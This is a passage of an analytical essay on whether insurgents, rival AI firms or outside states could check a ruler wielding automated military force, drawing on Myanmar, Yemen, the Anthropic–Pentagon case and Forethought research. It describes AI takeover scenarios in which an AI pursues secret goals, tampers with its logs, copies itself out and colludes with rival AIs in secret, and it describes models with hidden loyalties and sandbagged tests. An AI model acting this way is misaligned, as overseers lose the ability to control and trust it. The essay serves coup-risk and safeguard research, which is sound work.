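Myanmar's army then copied its enemies, buying 2,000 to 3,000 agricultural drones from China in mid-2024. It created a drone directorate, which China and Russia helped to train, and deployed large numbers of jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. It also asked China to stop drone parts from crossing the border. An agricultural drone that cost the rebels about $3,000 in 2023 cost around $6,250 two years later. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributed 40 drone strikes to the army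 and 12 to the People's Defence Forces in a count that ran to 25 February 2026.

On the ground the army has recovered much less. ISP-Myanmar's *MAF's Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) counts 101 towns lost since the coup. By the end of June 2026 the army had retaken 22 of them, three through Chinese mediation, and only 8.86 per cent of the lost territory. ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) puts the number of retaken towns at about 27 but still considers a decisive victory unlikely in the near term. The army has gained more since then. State media said in November that the army had captured a resistance command headquarters and ten other bases in the south. Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases* could not confirm the claim, though nobody has challenged it.

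Drones were only one reason for the recovery. The army began conscription in February 2024, and more than 60,000 young men joined, according to the BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes*. Insurgents told the BBC that these recruits helped turn the tide. China also pressed the ethnic armies to stop fighting, and most of them did not advance beyond their home areas. Arnold doubts that drones can pacify large rural areas. Myanmar's generals therefore needed more men as well as machines, so we can infer little from their recovery about an army that had only machines. It does show that a rebel advantage in commercial technology may last only until the government buys the same products, and that a government can usually keep buying them more easily than rebels can.

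### The Houthis and their suppliers

The Houthis, a movement from Yemen's northern highlands, have done better partly because they kept their suppliers. They took the capital, Sanaa, in 2014 with help from army units loyal to a former president, and seized large stocks of the army's weapons (Abdelrahman, *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile*, 2026). UN monitors found that Houthi fighters travelled on fake passports to Iran, Lebanon and Iraq for training (Cyprus Mail, *Iran and Hezbollah enabled Houthis rise says UN report*, 2024).

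In 2025 the United States hit Yemen's Houthis with more than 800 strikes in two months. Military experts from several countries told a UN panel that the strikes had a limited effect, because the Houthis still knew how to build weapons, according to the panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). By September 2026 the Houthis had advanced far enough to control the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to the Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen’s Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026).

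A study by the Century Foundation, an American think tank, found that 35 per cent of the Houthi supplies seized between 2021 and 2025 came from China and 21 per cent from Iran, according to Ekonomim's *Husilerin 25 ülkeye uzanan gizli silah ağı raporda deşifre oldu*. In the last two of those years, more than 80 per cent of what inspectors caught was parts and raw materials, not finished weapons. Seizures are a skewed sample, and a Chinese part may have passed through many private hands. But the pattern fits a shift by the Houthis to assembling at home weapons they once imported whole. That would explain why UN monitors call them less dependent on outside support, as Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone* reports, while another investigation, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*, found that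 foreign parts and Iranian support still sustain their programmes.

Rebels with drones can also need foreign patrons. An embargo on motors and batteries, meant to weaken a ruler, would hurt his opponents too unless someone smuggled parts to them.

Rebels against an automated state would also find it harder to arm themselves with their enemy's weapons. The Houthis and the Myanmar rebels could use captured artillery at once, because it needs no access code to fire. A captured drone may not respond to commands without the right code.

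The Houthis also show that an armed movement can become the kind of ruler that citizens need protection from. They control the telephone networks in their territory, which lets them read messages and intercept calls. Civilians who skip Houthi indoctrination courses can lose humanitarian aid. Yemen has roughly one gun for every two people, among the highest rates in the world, but the guns have not enabled people in the north to remove the Houthis.

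### The same model on fewer chips

Onboard AI could fix one of the Myanmar rebels' worst problems, since a drone that finds its own target doesn't need a radio link for the final approach. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout can recognise 64 types of military equipment and continue an attack after losing its radio and satellite signals. This takes a small model and a cheap processor, which a competent group could probably get.

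More capable models would help rebels plan, design weapons, read intercepted messages and break into computers. Rebels could hardly rely on a model hosted by an American company, which could see their requests and cut them off, but they could run an open-weight model privately. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

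Both estimates compare models on the assumption that the user has enough hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes 13 chips, which together draw about nine kilowatts, as much as seven or so American homes. A rebel group with 20 such chips could run one copy. The ruler in the earlier camera example, with 2,000 chips, could run about 150. If he used the same open model, his model would be no better than theirs, but he would still have a hundred times their compute. A group with only laptops would have to use a much smaller model, and would lag by more than the published gap.

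The difference in compute matters little when one good answer is enough, as when rebels need a design for a bomb release or a route that avoids radar. It matters a great deal for work that grows with the size of the country, such as watching every camera, reading every message or searching millions of lines of code, and governments have more of this work than rebels do. A large domestic AI company might match the ruler's compute, but ordinary citizens could not.

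### Numbers against quality

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple model of battle in 1914. Suppose R rebel drones of quality r fight S state drones of quality s, and every drone can see and shoot at the enemy. Each side then loses drones at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

dR/dt = −sS

dS/dt = −rR

Multiplying the first equation by rR and the second by sS makes their right-hand sides equal, so rR² − sS² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with more strength, meaning quality times number squared, therefore wins. Number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

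In an invented example, 25,000 rebel drones of quality 1 meet 10,000 state drones of quality 4. If a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers, the rebels' strength is 625 million and the state's is 400 million, so the rebels win with 15,000 drones left. If the state's drones have quality 9, its strength is 900 million, and it destroys every rebel drone and keeps about 5,500 of its own. The state needs a quality of at least 6.25 to offset the rebels' 2.5-to-1 advantage in numbers.

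The rebels could still beat the better drones by catching them in small groups. Suppose the state has spread its 10,000 drones of quality 9 evenly among ten garrisons that can't help one another in time. Each garrison has a strength of only 9 million. If the rebels attacked the garrisons one after another with their whole force, they would lose 90 million of their 625 million in strength and finish with about 23,100 drones. This is why insurgents avoid large battles and try to meet a small part of the enemy at a time, while the state tries to bring its forces together. The state gains the same advantage if it can find scattered rebel groups before they combine.

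Hiding also helps the rebels. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman adapted Lanchester's model to ambushes, in which the rebels can see the soldiers but the soldiers can only fire towards where the rebels might be. More soldiers still hit more rebels, but when a few rebels hide in a large area, most shots miss. Sensors that pinpoint the ambushers remove this advantage. ACLED reports that at Bhamo, in northern Myanmar, the army's drones with thermal and night-vision cameras made it much harder for rebels to advance.

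The Myanmar rebels also lost ground because they had taken towns and had to defend them. Arnold argues that this let the army concentrate its firepower on them, while jammers kept many of their drones out of the fight. Some rebels went back to ambushing convoys and cutting supplies on the highways.

Guerrillas usually hope to outlast their opponent, as the Taliban outlasted the Americans. A sole ruler fighting at home can't withdraw, and his machines don't tire. Commenters under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about whether he could win. One thinks no number of robots can secure mines and factories in a hostile country, so the ruler would need the inhabitants' consent unless he was willing to kill them or drive them out. Another replies that he needs very little consent if robots can do the mining and build more robots.

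The war in Myanmar partly supports the first commenter. It has destroyed more than 100,000 homes and displaced over 3.5 million people, yet the army's raids and air strikes on villages have not won back most of what it lost. But that army was short of soldiers throughout. A ruler who had enough machines and did not need people to work for him would be limited mainly by how many he was willing to kill.

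### What a small group can still attack

A small group has an advantage over the state because it can choose one target while the state has to guard them all. In November 2024 rebels in Myanmar attacked an airbase and an infantry base at Meiktila with 24 drones and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories, though the operation took nearly a year to plan. Earlier that year they sent five drones against the army's second-in-command while he was visiting Mawlamyine. Killing one general rarely ends a war, but a sole ruler would have to hide from his own citizens' drones as well as from foreign air forces.

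Wearing down his machines would be much harder. In the earlier embargo example, a ruler with 100,000 machines could hold out for about 19 years if he lost 10 per cent a year, but only 3.7 years if he lost 30 per cent. To raise his losses from 10 to 30 per cent, insurgents would have to destroy another 20,000 machines in the first year, or about 55 a day. Myanmar's rebels, with thousands of fighters and safe territory, averaged fewer than two recorded drone strike events a day. Even allowing for the strikes that ACLED doesn't count, a rebellion would have to be very large to exhaust an automated force through ordinary fighting.

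Depots, charging stations, power lines and data centres are better targets, since many machines depend on each of them. Sources told the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen that the loss of weapon stores had hurt the Houthis more than any other bomb damage. The ruler could spread the machines out, but he would then have more places to guard.

A software flaw could be the rebels' best target, because it might disable thousands of identical machines at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that the drones' software has 20 serious flaws, each independent of the others. The ruler's AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one, and the rebels' AI, with far less compute, has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. The rebels then have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the ruler's AI missed. If the ruler's AI caught 99 per cent, their chance would be about 2 per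 cent. The rebels' chances might be better than this if the ruler had got rid of most of his engineers, because he might then be slow to repair flaws he already knew about.

### Before a revolt begins

Myanmar's rebels raised money and recruits with videos on Facebook and TikTok, learned from online manuals and bought their drones from shops. A government that could read all the records these steps leave might arrest the organisers before they had any drones. Many of the rebels could also take refuge in territory that ethnic armies already held near the borders. People in Turkmenistan have no such refuge because the state controls the whole country.

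False alarms protect organisers less when the state can narrow its search. In the earlier example, a system that was right 99 per cent of the time flagged about 10,000 innocent people to catch ten real threats among a million. But if all ten plotters had to buy drone motors, and only 2,000 of the million people bought any in a year, the system could check only the buyers. It would then flag about 20 innocent people along with the plotters, and the police could question all 30 in a week. Smugglers could supply the motors without a record, but the plotters would have to trust the smugglers.

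Surveillance is already part of the wars in Myanmar and Yemen. Myanmar's army used drones to watch the crowds in 2021 while it was killing protesters, and ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership* (2026) describes surveillance and arrests of civilians in areas the army holds. In Yemen, the Houthis' control of telephone networks has led to arrests among their own members. Neither group can watch everyone all the time. With AI that could read and compare every message, they would need far fewer analysts, though people could still learn to avoid it.

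### When soldiers refuse to fire

Most people who oppose a dictator never take up arms, and nonviolent campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a regime or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Success rates have fallen for both since 2010. People may also choose peaceful protest more often where the regime is already weak, which could explain part of the gap.

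An important reason for the difference is that peaceful crowds can win over the men sent to stop them. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers who had fired on demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In Manila in 1986, marines refused to attack the crowds around a rebel camp, and Ferdinand Marcos fled. Soldiers don't always refuse. In Myanmar some deserted to join the resistance, but enough obeyed to crush the protests, and in Iran this January the gunmen also obeyed.

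The protesters in each case could still reasonably hope that soldiers would abandon the ruler, because a soldier can recognise his neighbours in the crowd or worry about how a new government will treat him. Assad's army fell apart in 2024 once its men lost hope of winning. Automated force would remove this possibility if the machines worked and nobody else could control them. Protesters would then lose the method that has worked most often, and rebels could no longer benefit from desertions.

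Citizens therefore have their best chance while the ruler still needs some soldiers. If he had replaced half his police with machines, the other half could still refuse orders, and might be more willing to if they expected to lose their jobs next. But most people would have to risk their lives before the machines had hurt anyone, when the only visible change might be a few robots guarding a depot.

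## Could rival holders of advanced AI inside the country stop a would-be sole ruler?

A rebel group with 20 chips cannot match a state's computing power, but a large AI company might. If several organisations in one country hold frontier AI, anyone who tries to seize power with one organisation's systems, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, has to overcome the others.

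### Who holds the best models

According to Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, do the most to advance AI. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The US government therefore buys its frontier AI from companies, so a president who wants the best models needs a company to supply them.

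Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

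Outsiders can only compare the models they know about. Anthropic held back Mythos, its strongest model for finding security flaws, from February to June this year. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably used up much of its lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. A company planning to take power could hide its lead for as long as its staff kept quiet.

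### What a rival could do

A rival could check another company's systems for hidden loyalties. Unlike most outside auditors, a rival at the frontier would understand AI about as well as the company it was checking. Forethought expects the methods for detecting hidden loyalties to improve, but warns that a company may not show auditors enough of a model's internals and training data. A rival also has a motive to look, since its business would suffer badly if a competitor's chief executive controlled an army.

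Anthropic and OpenAI tried a limited form of cross-checking in 2025, when each tested the other's public models for traits such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse. Neither company looked for secret loyalties in the models or had the other's training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that three rivals each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. The chance that at least one finds it is about 66 per cent. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, that falls to about 14 per cent. Companies using similar methods would tend to miss the same things, so the true benefit of having several auditors is smaller than in this example.

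Rivals could also defend networks by finding and repairing flaws in the army's autonomous systems before a small group tried to hack them. Some organisations in Anthropic's Mythos pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight live systems in 12 days, work that had previously taken a larger team months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed. People still have to confirm each flaw and approve the repair, and Anthropic expects this step to become the bottleneck.

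Equal ability would not be enough for the defenders. In the earlier example of 20 software flaws, the defenders find 90 per cent and the rebels find 10 per cent. If the attacker finds 90 per cent instead, his chance of finding at least one unrepaired flaw rises from 18 to about 85 per cent. Even if the defenders fix 99 per cent, his chance is still about 17 per cent. The defenders therefore need a head start as well as a good model, which is an argument for giving them access before anyone else.

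Courts and legislatures could use a rival's AI as an adviser. Forethought expects would-be rulers to use AI to find weak points in a constitution and to write legal justifications for illegal orders. A judge with an hour to rule on an emergency decree would benefit from a system equally good at finding flaws in those justifications. But the judge would have to trust the company that supplied it, which might have its own interest in the case.

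Finally, a rival could refuse to work for the would-be ruler. A refusal works like an embargo, and one willing seller can defeat it.

### How many rivals could become one

Forethought gives three reasons why the number of frontier companies may fall, the most familiar of which is cost. It cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and thinks data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving one more customer costs little, so AI has many of the features of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large firm can undercut all the others. For now, investors are willing to fund several competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market flotation in history.

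Once AI can do AI research, money might not be enough to keep a rival competitive. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and full automation makes research ten times faster. The leader would make 30 months of progress at the old pace before its rival automated too. The rival would still be only three months behind on the calendar, but its network defences might be hopelessly out of date. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Such a rule would slow this process and give rivals time to catch up.

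A government could also merge the companies. Forethought notes that some in the United States, including a congressional commission, have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A merged project might keep its lead for years, because a front-runner can buy more chips, sabotage competitors or lobby for restrictions on them.

Forethought also worries about power inside each company. Employees today can often use models with few safety restrictions because they need them for their work. If AI replaces the researchers, a few executives might be the only people left with access. They could have a model underperform on tests to hide its abilities from outsiders. If five frontier companies were run this way, as few as five people could control them, and each could watch the other companies only from outside.

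### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A head of state could also use the law to break a company that refused him. The most public test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the government's version of the model, and could not directly see how the military used it.

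In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

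On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to serve the military without restrictions. He also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

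Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The government relied on two supply-chain laws, and courts have disagreed about them. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it due process. She also noted that the government had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, called it a danger days later, and then kept negotiating with it.

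On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by a 2–1 vote. That law covers a risk from "any person", not only from an adversary, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. It relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required the government to show malicious intent.

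Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but the California injunction blocks the wider ban.

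The Pentagon had set a deadline of 30 September to end its work with Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it was on course to finish moving its classified work off Anthropic's systems by then. Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon for about seven months, during which the military still used Claude to support operations in Iran.

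Rival suppliers made that possible, though they did not accept every demand. OpenAI said in July that its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those terms seem to conflict with Hegseth's January memo, which required every AI contract to permit any lawful use. OpenAI may also find its terms as hard to enforce as Anthropic did.

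### What the government could demand next

The dispute partly supports both sides of the argument about rivals. Anthropic defied a president, won in one court and went public within nine months. The government still wants its technology. On 1 December unwire.hk reported that vetted American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud.

But that outcome depended on officials obeying a judge. A would-be sole ruler might ignore her, and he hopes to replace the officials who could refuse his orders. He would also call those orders lawful. If a contract allows all lawful uses, the government's lawyers first decide which uses are lawful, and a court may not rule until the machines are already on the streets.

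The appeals ruling creates another problem for Forethought's proposal that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup. A model that can refuse an order could also constrain an operation, which the majority treated as a risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company might therefore lose its military business over its safeguards even if it built them into the model instead of the contract.

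The government's position has a serious case behind it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can elect and remove a president, but not a chief executive. If Anthropic could switch off an army's AI whenever it disapproved, its head would himself be a potential sole ruler. But the court found that Anthropic had no such switch. The company was offering to leave, and being able to decline a sale gives a company far less power than being able to take back what it has sold.

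### Chinese companies and the Party

China's developers compete with one another as American ones do, but Segal says the Communist Party is clearly in command. The Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards its goals, including through a programme that speeds the flow of civilian technology to the army. Segal considers the stability of this relationship an advantage for China in the AI race. This relationship also means that a leader has little to fear from an uncooperative company.

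Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Days later the authorities stopped the flotation of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months, and in 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. He did not sue, and a Chinese court would have been unlikely to rule for him. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

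The Chinese Communist Party could stop a chief executive from seizing power with his company's AI, perhaps more reliably than Washington could, but it offers no protection against its own leader. If Xi Jinping wanted to rule through automated force, any resistance would have to come from inside the Party or the army, where he has been purging commanders. Chinese developers might help such insiders by publishing open-weight models that a rival faction could run. But the faction would still need chips and people willing to risk being caught using them against Xi.

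### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written two stories about how such struggles might go. The stories show how events could fit together but are not evidence that the events will happen.

In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three fictional American companies are about a month apart in AI development in 2027. The leader, OpenBrain, builds an AI system that secretly pursues its own goals. A whistleblower leaks evidence of this, and the President orders that the system and a rival company's AI test each other. The rival AI correctly concludes that OpenBrain's system is hostile, but that system has tampered with its own logs and casts suspicion on its accuser, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts down OpenBrain's system anyway. By then Chinese hackers have a copy, and the system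 later spreads itself around the world.

Competition in the story helps at first, since there is another frontier model to do the testing and a safer company to take over. But two of the three companies merge within months, and the President then uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. The threat of war finally leads the rival AIs to agree privately to divide the resources of outer space among themselves, and nobody outside the top of the US government learns of the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things often happen in the project's war games.

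*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the project's other story, deals more directly with a human ruler. An ambitious chief executive makes his company's AI secretly loyal to him, and the rest of society comes to rely on it. Members of the team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, if AI systems do not take over for themselves first. Assuming, purely for illustration, a 50 per cent chance that they do not, the overall range would be 1 to 10 per cent. These estimates are a few people's guesses, and the highest is ten times the lowest.

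The story's assumptions matter more than its numbers. It assumes that developers can give AI the goals they choose, that outsiders can't reliably tell what those goals are, and that one company has a commanding lead. The AI Futures Project accepts that a takeover would be harder if several companies stayed close together. American companies are a few months apart today, so none has a commanding lead, but one could gain it if automated research began to work as in the earlier example.

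### One national project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, examines the case for merging Western developers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. A single project would end the race between Western companies, so its managers could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor. Security efforts could also focus on one organisation. But the project would be a more tempting target for spies, and might push China to race harder.

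The risk of concentrating power is a strong argument against merging AI projects. With several projects, a chief executive planning a coup has to worry about other companies' models, and a president has to worry that one of the companies will refuse to help or reveal the plan. With one project, a single change of management could give someone control of all of it. Hadshar and colleagues lean against merging for this reason, though they think improving whichever arrangement emerges is more useful than fighting over the number of projects. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any single project against coups.

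ChinaTalk estimates that China would be more than a year behind without American work to follow. If that is right, the United States has some room to slow down or to accept the inefficiency of several companies, which weakens the usual argument that it needs a single project to stay ahead of China. Governments can also reduce the domestic race without a merger by applying the same speed limit to every company, as Amodei proposes. That would keep the rival companies in existence.

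### Dividing access and command

Forethought recommends that developers share strong capabilities with several independent groups. Anthropic already gives vetted security teams a model it withholds from the public, although it chooses whom to admit and on what terms. Amodei has also proposed that independent experts work inside frontier companies with the same access as employees. They could notice a secret training run or an executive with privileges nobody else had. Outsiders currently have little evidence of what happens inside these companies. Tech Trenches points out that the only evidence of Anthropic's recent pause in training comes from the company's own documents. However, Anthropic also disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

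Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of a country's armed machines, and one company has built a secret loyalty into its machines. Under Lanchester's rule, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so the other three-quarters would be nine times as strong as the disloyal quarter. Even if a surprise attack destroyed a third of the loyal machines, the rest would still be four times as strong. With only two suppliers, the same attack would leave the disloyal half more than twice as strong as the remaining loyal machines.

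This protection disappears if a hidden loyalty spreads to every machine, which could happen if all four suppliers used the same AI system to write their code and that system had the loyalty built in. It also requires the machines without that loyalty to fight, and in many past coups most of the army stood aside.

Buying AI from several suppliers does nothing to stop a head of state who lawfully commands all of them, and it can strengthen his position. Having more suppliers reduces the danger from any one company's hidden plans, but it also weakens any one company's refusal. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other companies to turn to. Guarding against hidden plans while keeping refusals effective would require all suppliers to have the same limits. No single company can impose those limits on the others, but Congress could, and OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk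 military uses.

The remaining remedy, proposed by Forethought, is that no single person, including the head of state, should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. In practice, machines might act inside the country only on orders approved by two officials from different institutions. Governments have been reluctant to divide command in this way. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the Insurrection Act lets him send troops into American cities on his own judgement. Until now he has needed soldiers willing to go. If robots replaced them, the law would need to provide another check on his decision.

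Leaders have some reason to accept such limits early. Forethought argues that people who didn't know who would end up in power would want strong protections. This includes today's presidents and executives, any of whom could lose out in someone else's coup. The argument becomes less persuasive to leaders as their own chances of taking power improve.

### Rivals who join forces or fight

Rivals restrain one another only as long as they prefer that to sharing power. Two chief executives could agree to divide a country, and a president could win a company's help by promising to ruin its competitors. Three people can reach such a deal more easily than three hundred generals, ministers and police chiefs can.

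Some coordination is harmless or even useful. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass humans, a few hours after Amodei called for legislation. Both proposals were public, and Congress can reject them. But rules that slow everybody can also protect the companies already ahead, and the same few people could coordinate in private on something worse.

Rival armed forces can collude against civilians or go to war with each other, and the generals who overthrew Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019 did both. Abdel Fattah al-Burhan led the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo led a separate paramilitary force that Bashir had built up partly to protect himself from the army. Each force was strong enough to check the other. In October 2021 they cooperated to remove the civilians from the transitional government. In April 2023 they went to war with each other, and the fighting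 has since driven more than ten million people from their homes.

Sudan's civilians had no force of their own, and neither commander depended on them enough to need their consent. Rival companies with automated forces would need civilians' consent even less. If those companies are to protect anyone but themselves, courts and legislatures must control some of the automated forces, or at least be able to stop them, before any company or president decides to use them.

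## Could a ruler of the leading AI country escape outside checks?

A ruler who bought his drones abroad would still depend on foreign sellers, and a stronger state could bomb him. The ruler of the country that leads the world in AI might escape both. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme version of such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination".

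The leading country could escape outside checks by military or economic means. The military route requires weapons that could disarm every rival, including those with nuclear missiles, before any of them struck back. The economic route is to grow, without attacking anyone, until the country produces nearly all of the world's output. Sanctions or embargoes by other countries would then cost it almost nothing. It could also outspend them on weapons. With 98 per cent of world output, it would need to spend only about 1 per cent of its own output on arms to match rivals who spent half of theirs.

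### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines the economic route to escaping outside checks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the piece speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

In recent history, economies have grown at fairly steady rates, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. AI that could do all human work, physical and mental, might change this, because a country could then use its output to make more workers. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to make still more workers, and the growth rate would rise.

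Davidson describes this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

In an invented example, k is 0.001, and the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40. The leader grows at 6 per cent a year at first and the rest at 4 per cent.

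| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the very end. For the first ten years other governments would see a strong economy pulling slowly ahead, but six and a half years later they would hardly matter. The formula reaches infinity shortly after that, which no real economy can do, so it can describe only a burst of growth that ends when technology reaches its limits. The leader's economy would still have to be doubling every month by year 16.5. Davidson finds it plausible that an economy at the limit of technology could double in weeks.

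He also notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. One common reason is that the slowest step in production limits the rest. A country with a billion AI engineers would still have to wait for concrete to set and for power stations to come online. If those economists are right, the feedback never starts, and the ruler can't escape outside checks through economic growth.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

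The formula treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the countries producing the other 75 per cent traded among themselves but not with the United States, then with the same k their output would grow from 75 to 750 in 12 years, while US output would grow from 25 to 36, less than 5 per cent of the total. Davidson therefore concludes that a country must begin the race with more than half of world output.

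He thinks the United States could pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he reckons that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. Since America's share is already 25 per cent, the eightfold rise has to be in its output relative to everyone else's. That would take American output from a third of theirs to eight-thirds, or 73 per cent of the total. China might pass half instead if building very advanced AI turned out to need a huge industrial effort.

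No country makes everything it needs, however. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make the most advanced chips alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, and its own output would soon recover if growth was already very fast. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

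A break in trade would delay the leading country less if it came later. In the formula, the time left before growth explodes is 1/(kY), where Y is output. A country whose output fell from 60 to 20 would have to wait 50 years instead of about 17. If its output had already reached 6,000, a fall to 2,000 would delay it by four months. A ruler would therefore want to keep trading until he could nearly do without it. Until then, his partners would have something he needed, and they could cut him off first.

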